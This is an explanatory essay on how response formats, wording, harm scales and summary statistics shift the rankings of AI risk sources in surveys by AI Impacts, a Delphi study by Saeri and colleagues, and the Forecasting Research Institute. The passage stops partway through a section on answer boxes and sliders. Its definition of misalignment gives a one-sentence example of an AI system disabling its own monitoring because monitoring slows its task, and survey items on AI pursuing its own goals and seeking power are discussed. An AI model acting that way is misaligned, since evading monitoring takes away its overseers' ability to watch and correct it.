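# How response format and wording change which AI risk source survey respondents rank first

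## What these surveys rank and how they ask

Surveys of AI risk measure which possible harms from artificial intelligence worry people, how likely they think each harm is, and how bad they think it would be. Researchers have surveyed people who publish in AI, specialists in AI risk, forecasters and the general public. Sorting the answers from highest to lowest produces a ranking.

The risk ranked first varies between surveys and between question formats. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, and the spread of false information ranked first (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Two years later, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed a panel of AI risk specialists for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three other risks tied for the highest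 severity score: AI systems with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. When the same specialists picked their three greatest worries, weapons and cyberattacks alone ranked first.

Rankings differ partly because people who know different things really disagree, and partly because of the questionnaire. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is asked rather than what it is about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

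### Four sources of risk

A risk source is the route by which AI leads to harm. Four are enough to sort most of what the surveys contain.

- Misuse is harm from people who deliberately use AI to do damage, as when a terrorist group designs a virus with the help of a language model.
- Misalignment is harm from an AI system that pursues goals its designers or users did not intend. An example is a system that learns to disable its own monitoring because the monitoring slows its task.
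- An accident is harm from a system that simply fails, with no bad actor and no wayward goal behind it: a medical model misreads a scan and the patient gets the wrong treatment.
- Structural risk is harm from how AI changes competition, power, work or institutions, without one culprit or one faulty system. Automation could strip most workers of their bargaining power even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted.

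Respondents usually see scenarios rather than these four names, and an analyst must later use judgment to sort the scenarios into sources. Some of the eleven scenarios that Grace and colleagues report are easy to place. Dangerous groups making engineered viruses is misuse, and a powerful system whose goals someone failed to set correctly is misalignment. Another scenario, in which AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion, is harder to place because it doesn't specify who wants the manipulation. It is misuse if a propagandist is behind it, but looks more like misalignment if a system ends up manipulating opinion while pursuing another goal.

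Similar labels can also refer to different sources of risk, so comparing surveys by label can be misleading. The false-information scenario in the AI Impacts survey mentions deepfakes, which suggests a person trying to deceive. Saeri and colleagues' "false information" item covers systems that mislead people inadvertently, which is closer to an accident, and their list has a separate item for disinformation.

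The hardest item to classify is "dangerous capabilities". Saeri and colleagues define it by what an AI system can do (deceive, design weapons, copy itself) and say that the harm may come through misuse, misalignment or plain failure. Their weapons-and-cyberattacks item covers only harm that requires a human to use the AI. They acknowledge that the two overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. A headline such as "experts fear misuse most" therefore depends partly on how the analyst classifies dangerous capabilities, because the survey's designers deliberately left the cause open.

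### From belief to ranking

Survey methodologists commonly divide answering into four steps. A respondent works out what the item means, recalls relevant considerations, forms a judgment, and fits that judgment to the answer format. The analyst then summarises the answers to each item and sorts the items. A feature of the questionnaire can change the ranking at any of these points.

Wording first affects how respondents understand a question. A description that is vivid or names a cause gives them a more definite event to think about than an abstract label does. Survey designers know that people may read a question in unintended ways. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey method describes asking test respondents to think aloud about what each question meant to them, then revising the questions.

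Closed lists differ most from open answers in how much they rely on recall. A closed list offers ready-made options, including risks that some respondents would not have thought of, while an open answer, which respondents write themselves, collects only what comes to mind unprompted. Single words matter too. AI Impacts suspects that "extinction" may bring to mind different causes than "permanent and severe human disempowerment" does, although its main questions join the two in one phrase. Saeri and colleagues warn that their thresholds for severe harm may be easier to imagine for security threats than for gradual social change, which could skew the scores.

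At the judgment step, answers depend heavily on what quantity respondents think the question is about. A scenario can deserve concern because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and Grace and colleagues say that their data cannot separate these. The time horizon also matters, since a slow harm has less time to unfold in five years than in thirty. The way the list is divided matters too, because people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they see (partition dependence). Splitting one risk into three items may therefore raise the total probability that respondents give it.

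The rating scale can also prevent respondents with a clear view from expressing it. Saeri and colleagues included harm to AI systems among their 24 risks, but none of the ten areas of harm on their severity scale covered AI systems, so they told the experts to use the human-rights column and adjust. Several experts wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than any view of the risk's importance, and the researchers left the item out of their main charts. The scale's thresholds matter too. In a pilot, the same team set the lower bound for a "catastrophic" financial loss at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after finding that some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion each year and would therefore have counted as catastrophic.

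Item order probably affects more than one step of answering. An early item can raise considerations that a respondent then applies to later items, and someone skimming a long list may choose the first option that seems good enough.

The analyst's choices come last and can reverse a ranking on their own. Suppose ten people estimate the chance that each of two risks ends in catastrophe. For risk A, nine answer 5% and one answers 60%. For risk B, all ten answer 8%. A ranks first by mean, at 10.5% against 8%, but B ranks first by median, at 8% against 5%. A also ranks first by the share of people who answered at least 10%, because of one person's answer. Real answers can be just as lopsided. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked for the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5% while the mean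 was 16.2%.

Respondents rated individual scenarios, not "structural risk" as a whole, so analysts must also choose how to turn a ranking of scenarios into a ranking of sources. They rarely explain that choice. In the AI Impacts list, worse economic inequality ranked near the top, while people struggling to find meaning once machines do nearly all the work ranked last. Both are structural risks, so structural risk ranks high if analysts use its top scenario and lower if they average its scenarios.

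### The surveys that recur

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the October 2023 wave, it contacted everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 people responded. A random subset of 1,345 rated the eleven scenarios on a verbal scale from "no" to "extreme" concern, and nearly everyone answered some question about extinction or comparably bad outcomes. The 2023 wave appears to be the latest with published results. AI Impacts wrote its *FAQ* around the time the journal version of Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' paper came out in October 2025, and it lists the 2024 results as "coming soon". Because AI changes quickly, the 2023 answers are better evidence of how question format affects responses than of what AI researchers think now.

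Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, led from the University of Queensland and MIT. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in several rounds, see anonymous results and may revise their answers. The 272 participants came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They answered in September, October and November 2025, and the results appeared in June 2026. The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

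The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Grace and colleagues list its participants as 88 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), 59 experts on AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 specialists in existential risk generally. The label "AI expert" may have been applied loosely, since AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) notes that one of its own contributors was invited as an AI expert without being one. The tournament bears only indirectly on rankings of risk sources, because its main AI question was how likely AI is to cause extinction by 2100, not by which route. It matters here because the institute also surveyed college graduates outside the tournament and varied the format in which they gave their probabilities.

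A smaller survey in AI Impacts' list came closer to asking for a ranking outright. Its organisers contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 responded. The organisers wanted to learn which existential risk scenarios the researchers considered most likely relative to one another, rather than to estimate the probability of any scenario.

### Three kinds of comparison

The best evidence that wording matters comes from experiments that randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question. Chance aside, the groups are alike, so a difference in their answers must come from the versions. AI Impacts used this method to test two ways of asking for the same belief about when a milestone would become feasible. It asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% or 90%, and the other half how likely the milestone was within fixed numbers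 of years. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, Grace and colleagues report that respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away.

In the same survey, however, half the respondents to a question about the priority of AI safety research saw an extra example of such research, on bias in AI models. The extra example made no detectable difference among 1,329 answers.

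When two versions of a question differ in several ways, random assignment can show that they produce different answers but not which difference is responsible. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would outdo humans at all *tasks* and others when machines could take over all *occupations*. The forecasts for an even chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. But the occupations question came after questions about specific jobs such as truck driver and surgeon, and only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know which of these differences, if any, produced the gap. An experiment on a single question also cannot show whether a format changes which item ranks first, because to do that the format must move some items more than others.

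Comparing formats within one panel shows their effect on rank order more directly, because the same group responds to the same list in two ways. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, experts spread 100 points of probability over five levels of harm for each risk within their own expertise. They also picked up to three top risks from the full list, without ordering them. Overreliance on AI came eighth by selection and twentieth by severity. Using the same panel and list removes a great deal of noise, but between 34 and 163 people scored the severity of any one risk, whereas all of them made the top-three selection. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences between specialists and non-specialists rather than between the two formats.

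Comparing one survey with another is the weakest method and also the most common, since it needs nothing but two published reports. The two main rankings of AI risks differ in every respect that could matter:

| | Grace and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who ranked the risks | 1,345 authors of AI papers | 272 specialists in AI risk |
| When | October 2023 | September to November 2025 |
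| Time horizon | 30 years | 5 years |
| List | 11 scenarios | 24 risks |
| Answer | One of four levels of concern | Probabilities for five levels of harm; a pick of three risks |
| Basis of the ranking | Share answering "substantial" or "extreme" | Mean severity; share who picked the risk |

Unlike the AI authors, the specialists also saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons before giving their final answers. If a risk ranks higher in one column than in the other, one or more of the differences in the table could be the reason.

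Surveys can be hard to compare even when one borrows its question from another. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard event, with a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey on extinction and disempowerment. The audience's median answer before the event fell in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. The organisers list several differences between the two surveys: the audience had chosen to attend, it came from a different population, the question had gained a qualifying word ("unimpeded"), people ticked ranges where the researchers had typed numbers, and more than two years of AI progress had passed. It is therefore unclear how much of the roughly tenfold gap is due to the wording.

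Grace and colleagues compare four survey results from 2023 on AI and job loss. In a Gallup poll, 75% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In a YouGov poll, 50% were concerned about AI replacing jobs, and in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 68% were concerned about mass unemployment. Among AI researchers, 47% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless. Grace and colleagues suggest that the harsher wordings drew lower figures because people find extreme outcomes less likely. The highest and lowest figures fit this explanation, but the middle two don't, since mass unemployment is a harsher outcome than AI replacing jobs and drew 18 points more. The highest and lowest figures also differ in ways other than harshness of wording. The lowest comes from the only group made up of AI researchers, and the highest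 comes from a question about what people expected, not what worried them.

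## Concern ratings, severity scores and probabilities of catastrophe

A survey can rank AI risks by how much they worry respondents, how much harm respondents expect from them, or how likely respondents think they are to end in catastrophe. These are different quantities, so the rankings will match only if the risks that worry respondents most also get the highest average ratings for harm and the highest probabilities of catastrophe.

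### What goes into a concern rating

When AI Impacts asked researchers to rate its eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, these five drew the most concern, Grace and colleagues report:

| Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| Manipulation of large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
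| Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations | 73% |
| Worse economic inequality, because AI benefits some people disproportionately | 71% |

The concern ratings mix likelihood with severity. A respondent can answer "substantial" for deepfakes because they are almost certain to spread and will do moderate damage, or for an engineered virus because it would kill millions, even if it is very unlikely. The table therefore doesn't show that the researchers expected false information to do more harm than engineered viruses. They may have been surer that it would happen.

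How soon a harm is expected probably affects ratings too. One specialist in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues named biased decisions, scams and misinformation as top concerns because they were already happening and "don't depend on speculative breakthroughs". Someone who thinks this way may rate a present harm above a larger one ten years away, even on a question that covers thirty years.

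AI Impacts also asked how much concern a scenario *deserves*, which differs slightly from how worried the respondent feels. A researcher who believes that banks already have AI fraud under control might say that it deserves little further concern, while still expecting large losses. Another part of the survey suggests that researchers distinguish between an important problem and one that needs more work now, although AI Impacts didn't ask how neglected each scenario was. That part summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. Grace and colleagues report that 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

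The misalignment scenario is missing from the top five, and answers to a separate question suggest that researchers may have thought it unlikely. AI Impacts listed eleven traits and asked how likely at least some state-of-the-art systems were to have each one in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. This is weak evidence, because a system with badly set goals could do great damage without seeking power, and because 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals.

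The order of a concern ranking also depends on which answers the analyst counts. Suppose 60% of people call one scenario a substantial concern and 15% call it extreme, while for another scenario the figures are 20% and 40%. The first scenario leads by 75% to 60% if both answers count, but trails by 15% to 40% if only "extreme" counts. Grace and colleagues use the combined share in their text, but the caption of their chart describes an order from most to least extreme concern, which the combined shares don't determine. The scenarios tied at 73% could fall in either order, and false information could lose its 15-point lead over inequality if enough of the people worried about inequality had chosen "extreme".

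### From probabilities to a severity score

Saeri and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity by having experts divide 100 points of probability among five levels of harm. The *severity likelihood heatmap*, an online chart from MIT FutureTech, where most of the study's core team works, gives the question's wording and defines the levels.

There is more than one way to summarise the answers. Expected severity is the average harm level, with each level weighted by its probability:

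$$\text{expected severity} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \times p_k$$

Here $k$ is the level, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and $p_k$ is the probability that the expert gives to that level. Catastrophic probability is $p_5$ on its own. Two invented risks show how far these can diverge:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0% | 3.4 |
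| Risk B | 30% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 2.9 |

The expected severity is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.4 for A and 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.9 for B. Risk A is almost certain to do real damage but has no chance of reaching the top level, while B has a 50% chance of doing very little damage and a 30% chance of catastrophe. The same estimates therefore rank A first by expected severity and B first by probability of catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a companion chart, also plots the chance of substantial harm or worse, which again puts A first, at 90% to B's 50%.

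Which summary is better depends on what the levels mean. The experts had definitions for ten areas of harm, three of which appear here in shortened form:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
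| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Each step up multiplies the financial loss by about 100 or more but adds only one point to the score. Going from a $5,000 loss to a $500,000 loss therefore adds as much to the score as going from a $5 billion loss to global economic collapse. This makes expected severity a poor guide to expected losses. If the five levels stand for losses of $1,000, $100,000, $10 million, $1 billion and $1 trillion, risk A has an expected loss of about $504 million and risk B about $300 billion, roughly 600 times as much. Almost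 all of B's total comes from the 30% chance of catastrophe. Someone who wants to minimise total losses should give far more weight to the probability of catastrophe than to the average severity level.

Catastrophic probability ignores everything below the top level and treats everything within it alike, so a $100 billion loss and human extinction both count as level 5. The probability also depends heavily on the threshold the designers choose. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but at least one of those tournaments set the threshold at 800 million deaths, compared with one million deaths or an equivalent harm in the Delphi study. The threshold can't explain the whole gap between the tournament and Delphi estimates, because the tournaments also surveyed different people, and forecasters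 with good track records tend to give extreme outcomes lower probabilities than subject specialists do.

A risk can also be catastrophic on this scale without killing anyone. MIT FutureTech explains that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied. A global loss of privacy or a loss of $100 billion is enough to reach level 5. The threshold for deaths is one million, so the two thresholds imply a value of $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not be equivalent across areas of harm, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that experts may have concentrated on the harm that was easiest to quantify. Two experts who both gave a risk a 20% chance of catastrophe could have had quite different events in mind.

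### One set of answers, two rankings

Before the second and third rounds of the Delphi study, the experts saw histograms of the group's answers and one another's written comments. The researchers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved effort but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The main results assume "business as usual", meaning that organisations and governments continue what they already do but take no further measures against AI risks. These are the five risks with the highest expected severity:

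| Risk | Expected severity | Catastrophic probability | Average level if not catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 3.08 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 3.09 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 3.19 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 3.13 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 3.21 |

Saeri and colleagues report the two middle columns, and the last column is calculated from them. For false information, the catastrophic level contributes 5 × 0.128 = 0.64 to the score of 3.44. The other 2.80 comes from the remaining 87.2% of the probability, so the average across the non-catastrophic levels is 2.80 ÷ 0.872, or 3.21.

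Ranking the risks by probability of catastrophe breaks the three-way tie for first place. Competition between developers falls about five points behind the other two and also drops below power centralization. It ties with the other two on average because experts expected it to do more damage in cases short of catastrophe. False information follows the same pattern, with the lowest probability of catastrophe of the five risks and the highest average level otherwise. The order in the last column is the exact reverse of the order by probability of catastrophe, mostly because risks with nearly equal averages can differ in one part of the distribution only if they differ in the opposite direction in another.

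The comparison between these two measures is unusually clean. Both come from the same answers by the same people to the same question, so only the analyst's choice of summary separates them. (The order within either column is less secure, because the confidence intervals overlap.)

Even a small change to the scoring would break the tie. If the catastrophic level counted for 6 points instead of 5, to reflect how much worse it is than the level below, dangerous capabilities would score 3.71, weapons and cyberattacks 3.70, and competitive dynamics 3.66. On the original 1-to-5 scale, the five averages lie within 0.05 points of one another, whereas the probabilities of catastrophe range from 12.8% to 21.5%. Averaging the levels also hides much of the experts' disagreement about catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found that experts' average scores clustered around "substantial" and that experts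 disagreed most sharply over how much probability to give to catastrophe.

Accounts of the study use different measures, so they order the risks differently. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own page, lists dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization as the most severe risks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) lists dangerous capabilities first, followed by cyberattacks and weapons, which is the order by probability of catastrophe. The executive summary of the paper by Saeri and colleagues omits competitive dynamics from its list of highest-severity risks, although no risk has a higher average.

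MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, the project's interactive ranking, sorts by the catastrophic level unless the user switches to the weighted average. Its instructions describe the figure as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", which is misleading because experts did not have to choose a single level. A figure of 20% could mean that every expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe, or that a fifth of them were certain of one and the rest ruled it out.

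### Where misalignment stands

In the Delphi study, the item closest to misalignment is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Saeri and colleagues report that the probability experts gave it of causing a catastrophe fell by 8 percentage points to 9% when they assumed mitigations were in place. The probability under business as usual was therefore about 17%, level with competitive dynamics and well above false information. But its expected severity was outside the top five, so it was no higher than false information's 3.44.

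This is a milder form of the pattern for risk B, and the experts' comments help explain it. Before the final round, they saw a summary of one another's reasons. Some thought that misalignment was unlikely but could quickly become catastrophic if it occurred. Others thought it implausible with current AI designs, and one argued that systems do harm because of the human values built into them, not because they have goals of their own. A panel split like this will give a fair amount of probability to both the top and bottom levels. Experts on false information had less reason to give much to either, since AI systems already mislead people and the open question is how much harm will follow.

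False information is therefore among the five most severe risks, while misalignment is not. But false information ranks seventh at best by probability of catastrophe, behind misalignment, the other four risks in the table and governance failure (around 14%).

Researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey also rated false information as deserving more concern than misalignment. The agreement with the Delphi averages is suggestive, but the two surveys define false information differently, and the Delphi panel's probabilities of catastrophe rank misalignment above false information.

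### Assuming that someone acts

Saeri and colleagues asked for a second set of probabilities under "pragmatic mitigations", a scenario in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to address AI risks. Expected severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. That looks like a fairly even reduction, but the differences between the leading risks are much smaller than the 0.17-point gap between the largest and smallest falls. Catastrophic probabilities fell less evenly:

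| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Two risks from outside the original top five join the leaders in the second scenario. Environmental harm has a 12% chance of catastrophe, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks, and inequality and unemployment has 11%. Misalignment and competitive dynamics both rank below them. The ranking of dangers if nothing changes therefore differs from the ranking of those that will remain after reasonable precautions.

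Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the largest falls came among the risks that started highest. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or their probabilities may have had more room to fall. The study can't distinguish between these reasons. A high starting point can't fully explain the drop for competitive dynamics, because its probability fell by more than half, while that of dangerous capabilities started five points higher and fell by less than half.

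The scenario itself may partly explain this. Assuming that companies and governments are making pragmatic efforts to reduce risk implies that they aren't racing as hard as they can, which removes some of the danger. The assumption doesn't reduce environmental harm in the same way, since one expert wrote that large models and data centres would go on consuming energy regardless.

The researchers kept the description of the scenario short because they worried that a more specific version, such as spending a set percentage of GDP on mitigations, would anchor experts on numbers whose practical meaning was unclear. As a result, experts may have imagined different policies, since the description fit both weak voluntary standards and strict regulation. The responses on misalignment suggest that they did. Several experts commented that they doubted current approaches would achieve a great deal, and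 one expected them to reduce the risk only slightly, yet the panel's average probability of catastrophe fell by nearly half.

### Picking three

The panel's other ranking came from the experts' picks of up to three top concerns. Saeri and colleagues preferred this format to a full ranking because experts in the pilot found it artificial to order risks beyond the first few. The most common choices were:

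| Risk | Share of experts who picked it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of the panel on average. About twice that share chose weapons and cyberattacks, but nearly three-quarters of the experts left it out. It ranks first because no other risk had more supporters, but the experts were far from a consensus that it is the worst.

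Only three of the five risks with the highest expected severity are in this table. False information is missing, but the table includes two related risks, deliberate disinformation campaigns and the loss of a shared sense of reality. Competitive dynamics is also missing, although it tied for first on severity. In their comments, experts described race pressures as enabling the most severe risks. An expert with that view could reasonably have scored competition as very harmful because of what it leads to, then used all three picks on the resulting harms. Misalignment is also outside the top five, despite its relatively high probability of catastrophe.

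The harm scale may help explain why overreliance on AI ranks twelve places higher when experts select their top concerns than when they score severity. The definition that Saeri and colleagues gave the experts includes emotional dependence, inappropriate relationships with AI systems and weaker social ties, but none of the scale's ten areas of harm covers any of these directly. To score overreliance highly, an expert had to connect it to something on the scale, such as deaths from bad medical advice, which wasn't necessary when selecting it as a top concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have been weighing concerns that the scale doesn't fully capture.

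The results may also depend on who answered. Only 111 experts claimed enough knowledge of overreliance to score its severity, and the others may have picked it because it was prominent in the news or in their own use of AI. The first-place ranking of weapons and cyberattacks has the same problem, since the whole panel could pick them but only 84 experts (31%) claimed expertise in them. The severity scores could also be biased. People may specialise in a risk because it alarms them, and they would then score it higher than the whole panel would have.

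The data are public, so an analyst should be able to find out how much of the discrepancy is due to the change of question. Among the risks each expert scored, the analyst could check whether the expert's top concerns were those they had given the highest expected severity or the highest probability of catastrophe. If experts on overreliance often picked it over risks they had scored as more severe, the question format would be the more likely explanation, whereas if most of the people who picked it had never scored it, the more likely explanation would be the difference in expertise.

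## Percentages, odds, sliders and answer bins

Even when a survey asks everyone about the same quantity, such as the probability that a risk ends in catastrophe, respondents have to turn a rough belief into a number. They may type a percentage, fill in odds, drag a slider, tick a range or divide 100 points among several outcomes. People with the same beliefs can give very different numbers in these formats. The effect on the ranking depends less on how much a format shifts the answers than on whether it shifts them more for some risks than for others.

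### When a distortion changes the order

Suppose someone believes that risk A has a 6% chance of ending in catastrophe, risk B a 0.4% chance and risk C a 0.1% chance. Various distortions would change their answers as follows:

| | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual belief | 6% | 0.4% | 0.1% | A, B, C |
| Every answer 1,000 times too low | 0.006% | 0.0004% | 0.0001% | A, B, C |
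| Rounding to whole percentages | 6% | 0% | 0% | A, then a tie |
| A menu with 1% as its lowest option | 6% | 1% | 1% | A, then a tie |
| Answer for C alone 100 times too high | 6% | 0.4% | 10% | C, A, B |

A distortion preserves the order of the risks if it affects every risk in the same way and still turns a higher belief into a higher answer. Rounding and floors create ties by turning different beliefs into the same answer. A distortion that affects one risk more than the others can reverse the order.

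In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and nuclear war a 0.074% chance. Rounding to whole percentages would have hidden this difference by making both figures 0%.

If a distortion is the same for every person and every risk, the risks' medians keep their order, but their means may not. Suppose two people put risk A at 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000,000, while both put risk B at 1 in 1,000. The mean probability is about 5% for A and 0.1% for B. But an analyst who averages the denominators from the same answers gets 1 in 500,005 for A and 1 in 1,000 for B, which makes B look far more likely.

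### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The institute found an enormous format effect in a public survey that it ran alongside the tournament. It questioned 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. They first gave percentages. The institute then went back to people from the same sample, showed them the probabilities of ten events and asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answers were:

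| Human extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Retellings sometimes mix up the rows. The 750,000-fold drop concerns extinction from any cause, not from AI.

Both medians fell by a similar factor, and extinction from any cause stayed above extinction from AI. This is weak evidence about rankings, because extinction from any cause includes extinction from AI and so must be at least as likely. Testing whether format changes the ranking would require comparing separate causes, such as AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war, in both formats. The percentage answers don't clearly rank these causes either, since the graduates' median for nuclear war was also 2%.

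The second survey asked for odds instead of percentages and also added examples. Respondents were answering for the second time, which may have made some of them reconsider. To separate these influences, the institute would need to randomly assign people to four versions: percentages or odds, each with or without examples.

Some evidence suggests that the examples influence people's answers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). When the researchers removed the least likely example from the list, several people chose the least likely one that remained. Karger said these people may be poor at judging small probabilities, or may only have meant that the risk is very low. If they only meant "very low", they would probably give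 the same answer for every risk they consider remote, and those risks would tie.

The percentages were not necessarily the better answers. Karger thinks most people have little feel for the difference between 1% and one in a million, because few events in daily life are that rare. He gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and then put it at about 15%. Someone who uses numbers this way may mean little more than "unlikely" by 5%.

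Examples can also raise an estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States would die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's guess, and extinction has no known frequency to check answers against. But if people are better at comparing some risks with lightning than other risks, examples could shift their estimates by different amounts and so change how the risks rank.

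Odds can also confuse people about which of two risks is greater. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against comparing chances such as 1 in 500 and 1 in 700, because readers may take 1 in 700 for the greater risk when they see the larger number. A respondent who made that mistake while filling in X would rank the risks backwards. Percentages avoid this problem but become awkward below 1%. To enter 1 in 15 million, a respondent would have to type 0.0000067%. Asking for the number of cases in a fixed total, such as 1 billion, would avoid both problems, since 1 in 15 million is about 67 in a billion.

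### Did the AI researchers mean 5%?

Given this result, the AI researchers who typed 5% in the AI Impacts survey may have meant a far smaller probability. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gave several replies in the AI Impacts *FAQ* of October 2025.

It's hard to see how rounding could produce an answer of 5%, because a person who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. But respondents could still be using "5%" loosely to mean "unlikely". The graduates' median estimate for extinction from any cause was also 5% before it fell to 1 in 15 million.

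Grace also points out that many researchers gave 10%, 50% or more, and that it would be strange if all of these were confused attempts to enter tiny numbers. This is a stronger argument, because anyone who explains away the 5% answers must also explain why so many people chose much higher ones.

Grace also replies that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI should give lower estimates, since they would probably have come across such examples. Their estimates were similar to other researchers' or somewhat higher. But people who think AI is dangerous have more reason to spend time on the subject, so careful thought could have lowered their estimates without this comparison showing it.

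Grace knew of only one observation of the effect and doubted that answers given after such prompting were more reliable. AI Impacts reports similar medians, 5% or 10%, from four versions of its own questions about extinction or comparably bad outcomes. But none of the four asked for odds after giving examples of rare events, so their agreement doesn't show what that format would have produced.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, as of September 2024, the institute had not tried the format on superforecasters or experts. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee expected a smaller effect in the tournament than among the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. Even a much smaller effect could matter, since a thousandfold drop would turn the experts' 3% estimate for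 extinction from AI into 0.003%.

The institute was also running a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on events whose frequencies are known. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some formats seemed to produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger wasn't sure the result would hold. Such an experiment can show which format suits rare events in general, but not directly whether that format also suits events that have never happened.

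### Boxes, sliders and buttons

How respondents enter a percentage matters too. For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 members of the American public in four rounds. They asked how likely very advanced AI, if developed, would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. People answered in a text box, on a slider or with buttons showing ranges, then read an argument about AI risk and answered again.

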